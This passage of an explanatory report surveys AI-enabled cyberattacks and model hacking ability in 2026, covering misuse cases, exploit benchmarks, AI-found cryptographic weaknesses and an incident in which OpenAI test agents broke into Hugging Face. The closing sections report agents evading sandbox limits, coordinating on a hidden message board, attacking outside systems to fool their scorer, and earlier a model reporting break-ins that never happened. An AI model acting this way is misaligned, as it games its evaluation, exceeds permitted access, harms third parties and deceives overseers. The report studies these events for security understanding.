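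The selected cases look less typical when compared with a broader sample. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compared a year of misuse with MITRE's catalogue of attack methods. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned by March 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The most common use, found in about 560 of the accounts, was making attack tools such as malware. A few attackers handed whole stages of an intrusion to agents, but programming help was still the usual form of misuse.

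### Running agents at someone else's expense

Agents use a lot of computing power, and attackers have avoided paying for it by stealing API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service. ShinyHunters affiliates stole a victim's keys and used them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The French activist's campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Google found that some victims of such theft faced more than $100,000 in charges in a single day.

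Stolen keys also weaken Sancho's argument that an AI company can end a campaign by withdrawing access. An attacker with several stolen keys can switch to another when the company revokes one, and each key makes the attack look like a paying customer's activity. exploit_agent could also use models running on its operator's own hardware, which no AI company can shut off.

### The Binance theft

The largest theft of the year shows how hard it can be to tell whether AI played an important part in an attack. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in November. According to Futurism, Binance's investigation found that the hackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool.

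Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the other steps in the Binance theft needed no AI. The hijacked tool belonged to Binance, so in Segal's view what was new was that the victim had AI. If so, the theft shows that companies create new weaknesses when they give AI tools access to their systems, which is a serious problem but a different one from AI making attackers more capable.

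Whether the Binance theft is classified as "AI-related" matters because the sum is about seven times all the losses that people linked to AI in their complaints to the FBI in 2025. An analyst who includes it could report a huge increase in AI crime based on one case.

### The cases compared

| Case | Technique | Attacker | Speed | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login-bypass exploit (Google, May) | Zero-day, plus stolen passwords | Established criminals | Unknown | People planned the attack; AI probably helped find the flaw and write the exploit |
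| exploit_agent | N-days | Russian-speaking, otherwise unidentified | Started work whenever an update appeared | Set-up only, as far as the break-in |
| CAIRN against universities | One apparent zero-day; known flaws and password guessing | Probably linked to China | 11 minutes to find the zero-day; up to 16 hours on failures | Supplied addresses and a goal |
| CyberStrikeAI | Familiar weaknesses | Unknown | At least 19 organisations tested in a short period | Little within the automated workflow |
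| GTG-20006 | Phishing and malware that agents rewrote | Russian state-linked spies | Malware rebuilt automatically after detection | Adjusted workflows and directed some intrusions |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Mostly stolen credentials | Criminals | Tokens from over 40 companies in 34 hours | Set goals; agents did most of that theft |
| GTG-10007 | Zero-day research; weak or stolen passwords | Chinese-speaking group, including two students | Over a dozen possible zero-days in a month | Built the system and took part in intrusions |
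| GTG-50029 | New WordPress flaw; exposed data | One French-speaking activist | Campaign lasted a month | Directed the agents |
| Binance theft | Deception and a hijacked AI tool | North Korea, according to the FBI | Months of preparation | People prepared the attack; AI's importance is disputed |

Four of the nine rows involve new flaws, whereas the main cases of 2024 and 2025 relied almost entirely on familiar techniques. Only two of the four include a reported use of a new flaw against a real victim, and neither was among the year's largest thefts.

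### Who sees these attacks, and what they sell

Nearly all of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products or services. Palo Alto Networks lists 13 of its products and services at the top of its article on CAIRN. Hultquist's advice that defenders need more automation suits Google, which is developing AI security tools. Anthropic sells the models that attackers misused.

These interests are a reason to be cautious about any single headline, but they don't explain the change over the year. Google had the same reason to sound alarming in February, when it reported only productivity gains. Trend Micro would also profit from alarm, yet it stressed how little the attackers' methods had changed.

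The evidence is also easier to check than it was in 2025, when the public had only Anthropic's account of GTG-1002. Google, Amazon, Palo Alto Networks and the security firm NorForge all reported malicious use of CAIRN. The US cyber security agency CISA has added the MONAI Label flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. This supports Amazon's account of the attack, but not Amazon's claim that agents found the flaw unaided. Academics have mostly commented on the companies' findings rather than produced new evidence. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep their advantage in long, targeted operations, while AI lets smaller criminal groups do work that once required a specialist.

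Victim counts from different companies should not be added together, because several companies may have found the same operators. Some apparent attacks are harmless. NorForge identified more than 20 exposed CAIRN control panels that were probably malicious, but also a considerable number that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers (Snorre, 2026, *Inside Cairn*).

A bigger problem is that investigators found exploit_agent, the CAIRN attack on universities and the three campaigns against Japan because the operators had left their servers open to the internet. People who make that mistake are probably careless in other ways. Google finds it somewhat reassuring that autonomous tools leave noisy traces, which make them easier to detect, but that impression comes partly from attackers who were easy to catch.

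## Can AI find and exploit software flaws that human experts miss?

Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models in the cases it reported in September 2026, so AI can probably do more than it did in the year's attacks. Tests are a better guide to its abilities, because researchers can give a model plenty of time and computing power and check its results.

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills. The exploit for the hospital's booking system took only a few lines of script, but well-defended software is much harder to exploit.

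### Why building the exploit was the hard part

Most operating systems and browsers use programming languages, such as C and C++, in which a small mistake can let outside data spill into the wrong part of the computer's memory. Usually the program crashes. To take control of the machine, an attacker has to put the right data in exactly the right place. Modern systems make that difficult by shuffling the layout of memory, so the attacker doesn't know where anything is. Browsers also run the code from web pages in a sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. An attacker may need one flaw to learn the layout, another to change data in memory, and a third to get out of the sandbox.

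Few people could do this work, and the result had to be reliable because an attacker may get only one attempt at a target. Many flaws therefore did little harm even after someone found them.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between showing that a flaw exists and showing that an attacker could use it to do damage. Most earlier tests of AI models asked only for a "proof of concept", which does the first, often by crashing the program, but not the second.

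### Automated search before Mythos Preview

For decades, people have used software to look for flaws in other software. The most successful method is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Some people worried that fuzzers would help attackers, and Carlini and colleagues write that fuzzers did, but fuzzing has since become an essential part of defence. OSS-Fuzz, a large project, uses it to continuously test important open-source software.

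Fuzzers rarely find flaws that only an unusual combination of inputs will trigger, and they miss mistakes that don't cause a crash, such as the login flaw that Google reported in May.

Language models can read code and work out what it is supposed to do. In November 2024, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, before the faulty code reached an official release. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the teams' systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, wrote fixes for them, and also found some real flaws. Both projects were mainly about finding and fixing flaws, and neither showed that AI could build difficult exploits.

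### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

For each search, Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave Mythos Preview a short, plain-English prompt to find a security flaw. The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then examined one file each, starting with the highest rated. Each copy read the code for possible flaws and ran the program to check them. Another copy read the reports and discarded flaws that were real but trivial.

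The team concentrated on memory flaws, partly because a standard tool can confirm them automatically. This greatly reduces the risk of mistaking a model's false report for a real flaw. The team had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 112 reports from the older model Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine.

The best-known result comes from a test in which Carlini and colleagues asked models to turn known flaws in Firefox into working exploits. The flaws were in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code that makes web pages interactive. Opus 4.6 had found them, and Mozilla had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws, the difference between the scores reflects only the ability to exploit them. However, the 181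 successes are a count of successful attempts, not of separate flaws, and the exploits were run against the JavaScript engine on its own, without the rest of the browser's defences.

Another test measured both skills together. Researchers ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in outside data) in roughly 1,000 open-source projects. They graded the worst crash the model could cause on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does next.

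| Worst result | Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2: minor crashes | About 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4: more serious crashes | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5: complete control | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview caused slightly more than twice as many minor crashes as each older model, and it was the only model to take complete control of any program. It took control of ten programs, all with the latest security fixes. It succeeded in about one run in 700, which would be a poor rate for a person but is good enough for a model that can run thousands of times.

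In some cases the model both found a flaw and exploited it without human help. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, and within several hours had written an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet complete control of certain servers. An outside research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. Carlini and colleagues admit that, from reading the code, they might have expected FreeBSD's built-in protections to block such an attack. They learned that the protections didn't cover that part of the program only because the model tried the attack.

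In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not get past the system's layered defences to exploit any of them. When it started with an ordinary user's account on the machine, however, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two to four flaws. Carlini and colleagues conclude that defences that only make an attack tedious may lose much of their value, but that hard barriers will remain important.

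### How serious were the flaws?

By April 2026 Anthropic had thousands of reports that Mythos Preview had rated as high or critical in severity. Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. Their rating matched the model's in 89 per cent of cases and was within one level of it in 98 per cent. If the rest are similar, Anthropic has found more than a thousand critical flaws.

That estimate depends on the 198 being typical, but Anthropic sends its most severe findings to reviewers first. A severity rating also describes how much damage a flaw could do, not whether an exploit for it works.

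Anthropic could describe very few of the flaws when it published, because the makers of the affected software had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of them. For some of the others, it published a digital fingerprint of its report on each one. Once a flaw is fixed and the report is public, anyone can check the report against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April.

### Why nobody noticed a 27-year-old flaw

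The oldest flaw was in the operating system OpenBSD. When computers communicate over the internet, the sender numbers the data and the receiver reports which parts have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a new report comes in, OpenBSD removes any gaps that have been filled and, if necessary, adds a new one to the end.

The code, which dates from 1998, checked that the end of each reported range made sense but did not check the start. This mistake was normally harmless. The code also updated its list incorrectly. If one report removed the only gap in the list and also required a new one, the program would try to attach the new entry to the one it had just deleted, and the machine would crash.

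A reviewer who noticed the second problem could reasonably have ignored it, because triggering it seemed to require a number that was both below one value and above a higher one. But these numbers wrap around when they get too large, like the hours on a clock, where one o'clock comes before or after seven o'clock depending on which way you count. Because of the missing check, OpenBSD could accept a number so far out of range that both comparisons came out true.

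A reviewer could find the flaw only by connecting three facts that each looked harmless. A fuzzer would have had to hit the right combination by chance. The model could run the program to test whether a suspected flaw was real, and it had no reason to treat the code as already checked.

The search that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which search would succeed, so the fair cost is the total for all thousand runs, just under $20,000. Finding the flaw was impressive, but because it lets an attacker crash a machine and not take it over, it is little evidence of the model's ability to build exploits.

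FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video, had a 16-year-old flaw with a similar explanation. The flaw appears only when a video frame is divided into more than 65,000 pieces, and real frames have only a handful. Researchers have written papers on how to fuzz such software, yet their tools missed it. This flaw was not critical either, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to exploit.

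### Did Mythos Preview improve more at finding or exploiting flaws?

In June, the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

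ExploitBench, a new benchmark and one of the most informative, uses 41 now-fixed flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. It gives a model each flaw and its fix, then automatically checks for 16 abilities that an attacker would gain on the way to complete control of the engine. Mythos Preview gained complete control with 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model on the leaderboard to gain complete control did so with two, and it needed specially built software.

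ExploitGym tests whether AI models can exploit 898 flaws in V8, Linux and other programs. Cheng and colleagues report that, with two hours per flaw and some defences switched off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases (17 per cent) and Opus 4.6 in 15. They estimate that a third or more of the flaws could never give an attacker the control that counts as a successful exploit, so Mythos Preview's success rate on the exploitable flaws was probably higher.

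The improvement in finding flaws is less certain. The number of serious flaws made public among 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million worth of free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as much. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's clearest advantages at finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

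Stanislav Fort of the security company AISLE went further and argued that much cheaper models could already do most of this work. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave small open models the sections of code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), according to an excerpt in the LessWrong post *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. Another small model worked out the core of the OpenBSD flaw.

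Fort had already done the hardest part for the models by choosing the code. According to the essay *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, they also received a description of what to look for and other hints. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the models caught the real flaw in 18 out of 18 tests but also raised 12 false alarms in 18. At that rate, searching 1,000 files with one real flaw would produce more than 600 false alarms for someone to check.

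A better argument for AISLE is that its own system searched FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished and, according to AISLE, found three more vulnerabilities without hints from Anthropic's results. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* quotes Fort's argument that a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. AISLE did not rule out that Mythos Preview was better at building exploits, where the benchmarks show the largest gap.

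### Newer models

Other developers soon caught up on some tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave several models expert-level tasks in areas such as exploit building and cryptography. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of them and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6 per cent. Epoch AI cautions that some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to separate the best models. But the institute's main conclusion was that these abilities come from general progress in reasoning and programming, which fits Anthropic's statement that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for them.

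Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and described it as modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. The next large reported improvement came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model may have memorised some answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different V8 flaw it recalled from training. Mythos Preview had built an unusually reliable exploit for the assigned flaw, so Astra's perfect score doesn't mean it is better than Mythos Preview at every task.

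OpenAI therefore made a new version of the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, reports a peak success rate of nearly 40 per cent, apparently on this version. Memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole drop from the older test, because OpenAI counted a flaw in that test as solved if any of five attempts worked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws while trying to exploit the recent ones.

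Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym. The score is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17 per cent, because OpenAI used an updated set of 869 flaws and set no time limit.

The most realistic test targeted a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code, some standard tools and a goal, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself. They supervised it for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research. After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an exploit that escaped the sandbox. The experts then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. It succeeded against the operating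 system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and devices, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an exploit for a popular database that let an attacker run commands on the server. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra's browser exploit worked only with the sandbox turned off.

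This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result. Much of the disagreement may be because the targets were different and OpenAI concentrated a great deal of computing power on just two of them. The safest conclusion is that Astra can break into some very well-protected software given enough time, but not reliably. Irregular's difficulty ratings are predictions and may not be very informative, since Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated "hard" but only 30 per cent of the "medium" ones.

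### Weaknesses in encryption itself

The flaws described so far are mistakes in programs, which their makers can fix with an update. Encryption can also fail because the mathematical method behind it is weak. A program that follows such a method perfectly is still insecure, and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another.

In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found two mathematical weaknesses, one of them in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. The US standards agency NIST was considering HAWK because it is meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Researchers knew that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow a faster attack, but nobody had found such a symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*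 (2026), Mythos Preview found it after about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the effort needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, making the attack 67 million times easier. The larger versions are still impractical to attack, and nobody had put HAWK into use.

The other weakness was in a simplified form of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data. AES scrambles data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still impractical because it requires the victim to encrypt about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of the attacker's choosing.

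At first the model did not seriously attempt the AES problem because it treated improvement as impossible. A researcher told it several times to stop looking for easy results, and it produced the main idea three days after the last prompt. Two researchers, who were not cryptographers, then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because it can be run in practice on the smallest version of HAWK. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, adds that even a computer-checked proof needs a human expert to confirm that it proves the right claim.

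More serious findings followed. On 2 December the US National Security Agency, citing discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they are as old as the methods. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

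The statement does not name the affected methods. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Cloudflare head Matthew Prince said he had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem covers anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. These two families of methods help secure most websites. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to replace them in their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they intended.

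*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a confusing week of announcements. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic also published a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, which outside cryptographers judged impractical. According to the joint statement, this work is unrelated to the weaknesses reported to the government.

### What "beyond human capacity" could mean

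The claim that AI finds flaws beyond human capacity can mean that no expert could find them, or that experts could but have never had the time. Most of the evidence from software supports the second meaning.

The clearest example is Firefox, where Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws found by Opus 4.6 and then, in a single release, 271 found by Mythos Preview, according to *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Mozilla said it had seen none that "couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher", as The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports. Still, no human team could have found so many so quickly, though many were probably minor. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* notes that only three entries on the official list of security flaws are credited to Claude.

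In AISLE's experiment, a small, cheap model explained the core of the OpenBSD flaw once someone showed it the right code, which also suggests that the reasoning involved is not superhuman. The hard part was finding that code among thousands of files, and a skilled person with unlimited patience could have kept looking.

We would also expect AI to find little in software that people have already searched thoroughly, and this happened with curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools.

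Exploit building also fits the second meaning, though less neatly. Seunghyun Lee, one of ExploitBench's creators, recognised the plan behind Mythos Preview's unusually reliable V8 exploit. Lee and another expert had discussed the same idea and "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. They could imagine the exploit but didn't think it was worth the effort. A model can attempt many ideas that people abandon as too tedious, which could produce exploits that no human would have built.

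Nobody has run the most direct test, which is to give skilled reviewers the same files as the model and as many paid hours as they want, then count the flaws they miss. Without that test, a flaw's age is weak evidence that experts can't find it. A flaw that survives for 27 years may be extremely hard to see, or it may be in a file that few people have read carefully.

Cryptography is the best place to look for discoveries that experts could not have made, because they have studied it so heavily. The HAWK result is a modest example, because experts had studied HAWK for only a couple of years and people sometimes break proposed methods late in the process without AI. SIKE, an earlier candidate for the post-quantum standards, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. The AES result is more impressive because few methods have received as much attention, but it improves on a long series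 of human attacks.

If the December weaknesses are in RSA or elliptic curves, a lack of expert time would be a poor explanation for why people missed them. Mathematicians have been trying to break RSA since 1977, and success would have made any of them famous. Human researchers might still have been one idea away from the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI are keeping their methods secret, for good reason, so outside cryptographers can't yet judge how far the models went beyond what people already knew.

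## Can AI carry out an attack from start to finish on its own?

A working exploit gets an attacker onto one machine, which is only the start of an intrusion. A model that is very good at writing exploits could still fail at a later step, such as getting from the imaginary hospital's booking server to its patient records.

### Building a company to attack

Most tests of hacking ability are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a machine to find hidden text, called the flag. *PACEbench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) criticizes these puzzles for starting from a "presumption of guilt", because the solver knows the machine has a flaw, whereas a real attacker may spend hours on a server that has none. Puzzles also tend to test one skill at a time.

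A test on a cyber range, which is a simulated network, is closer to a real intrusion. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has experts build ranges in which machines, services and vulnerabilities form a chain of steps. On the hospital's network, one step might be to recover an administrator's password from the booking server, and the next to use it on the machine that stores the backups. AISI counts the steps a model completes, and an attempt succeeds only if the model reaches the end of the chain.

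Evaluators also need proof of each success, because models sometimes report break-ins that never happened, as Claude did during the GTG-1002 campaign. PACEbench generates a new flag for each test and puts it in a file or database that the agent can reach only by breaking in. The agent scores only if it submits the flag.

Long attacks are difficult partly because small error rates compound. A model that got each step right 95 per cent of the time, without retries, would finish a 32-step attack about one time in five. At 90 per cent, it would finish about one time in thirty. In practice, models can retry failed steps, so success depends on whether they keep trying as well as on how skilled they are.

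### The 32-step attack

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress near that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could probably have got further.

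A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the same model. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added results for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three related models.

| Model | Finished The Last Ones | Result on a second range |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) | Could not finish Cooling Tower |
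| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 of 10, depending on the source | Reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life in 1 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 10 | Reached step 21 of 23 in Doing Life in 3 of 10 |

Seven successes in only ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent, so the table can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol is better than the newer Mythos Preview. The improvement since Opus 4.6, which never finished, is much clearer.

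Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the equipment, so its failure is weak evidence about how well it can attack industrial systems.

AISI also uses a set of shorter, separate tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed the six longest tasks, which take experts between 8 and 12 hours, on every attempt, even with a small budget of 2.5 million tokens, so the set had become too easy to measure the best models.

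AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If that gap held, a downloadable model as good as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that it could not predict from this measurement whether downloadable models would match the sudden improvement in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

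### What the simulated network lacked

AISI's ranges leave out much of what makes a real company hard to attack. The networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. They have few defensive tools and no security staff trying to stop the intruder. The model also isn't penalized for setting off alarms, so it can keep trying passwords until one works.

Defenders could make a large difference over a long chain of steps. Suppose they had a 3 per cent chance of noticing the intruder and shutting it out at each of the 32 steps. Even an agent that never failed a step would then finish only 38 per cent of its attempts. The 3 per cent is invented, but the example shows why a high score on an undefended range may not carry over to a company that watches its network.

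Doing Life is somewhat more realistic. Every machine runs antivirus software, and the range's designers switched off some old, insecure features. No model in the table finished it, although GPT-5.6 Sol got within two steps of the end three times. AISI considers the two ranges similarly difficult overall. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol can attack at least small company networks with weak security, once somebody gives the model access and tells it to attack.

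Over two weeks, AISI staff also used several models to look for mistakes in the settings of a test copy of its research platform, which runs in a defended cloud environment. According to AISI, they found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Staff organised the search to fix the platform, so it did not test whether models can carry out an attack on their own. Still, it suggests that even an organisation that specialises in AI security can have weaknesses that models help to find.

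### A test with harmless machines and firewalls

PACEbench comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and offers a check from outside the leading US companies. It has 32 environments, which add the difficulties of a real network one at a time:

- Seventeen have a single vulnerable machine.
- Seven have several machines, usually including some with no known flaw.
- Five require the agent to break into one machine in order to reach another.
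- Three protect the vulnerable machine with a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports results for ten models available by January 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best. It solved 59 per cent of the single-machine tests, but scored 37 per cent on tests with several machines and 13 per cent on the chains. Many agents wasted effort on machines with no vulnerabilities. In the longest chain, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took over the first machine but could not use it to reach the second network, and no model completed the chain.

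*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concluded that current models could not plan a whole intrusion. That conclusion is out of date, because Mythos Preview finished a much longer attack chain within about two months. The effect of the harmless machines may last longer, because an agent that investigates everything takes more time and creates more activity that defenders could detect.

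The results for the firewalls are unclear. According to the text, no model got past any of them, but the table of scores shows one success each for three models and includes these successes in their overall scores. Either way, a firewall that applies fixed rules is a weaker test than a security team that can react.

### GPT-5.6, Astra and "hardened" targets

OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. The seven successes on AISI's range are consistent with this, because the range simulates a company with weak security. OpenAI instead had the model spend several days at a time looking for flaws in widely used, well-protected software, including browsers. GPT-5.6 Sol found promising flaws and built parts of exploits, but never a complete one. OpenAI thought the model's main weakness was judging which flaws deserved more work.

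That limit lasted less than two months. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had built complete exploits for a hardened browser and the core of an operating system, one reason it put Astra in its highest category of cyber risk. A hardened browser has strong protections built into the program, and Astra succeeded against protections of that kind. A defended company also has people and tools looking for intruders. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives no score on AISI's ranges.

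Irregular's tests provide some evidence about the rest of an attack. OpenAI reports that Astra's average success rate in CyScenarioBench, which covers long operations with many stages, was 59 per cent, up from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set of shorter challenges, Astra always succeeded at simulated network attacks but scored 52 per cent for evasion, or getting past security measures, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 per cent. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, despite its failures against fully hardened targets.

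If these scores reflect Astra's real abilities, it got much better at carrying out attacks but no better at hiding them. The lack of improvement in hiding would matter little at the imaginary hospital if nobody reads its logs, but it would matter a lot at a bank where staff watch the network all night.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, two days after OpenAI published its findings on GPT-5.6, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, then disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.

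OpenAI had been testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which models try to turn known flaws into exploits. The company had reduced the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks so that it could measure their full ability. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, though some GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part.

The agents were supposed to work separately, with no internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files to an improvised message board in less than a week. They shared discoveries and divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

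OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an attack that AI models carried out on Hugging Face. No person chose the target or directed the attack. The models found Hugging Face login credentials that users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and combined them with previously unknown flaws to break into the company's systems. They then ran their own code on dozens of servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's internal messaging platform.

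After that, agents attacked OpenAI. Between 13 and 19 July they worked their way to full administrator access on one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. An OpenAI security alert on 19 July led to the discovery of the attacks. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not known until then that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

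One OpenAI team had already seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who responded to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They fixed some weaknesses and accidentally erased the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

### What were the agents after?

The agents were trying to pass their test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these 198 were impossible because the flaw in question could not produce a working exploit. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and as they kept working, some tried increasingly risky ways to cheat.

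METR, which investigated the attack, thinks the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, Fortune (2026) had explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags they needed. They expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained the flags in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could simply have submitted the flags, and the attack did not improve their scores.

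In its report, OpenAI still describes looking up solutions online as a main cause of the incident. The two explanations may apply to different agents or different days. Neither involves money, spying or a wish to do damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously.

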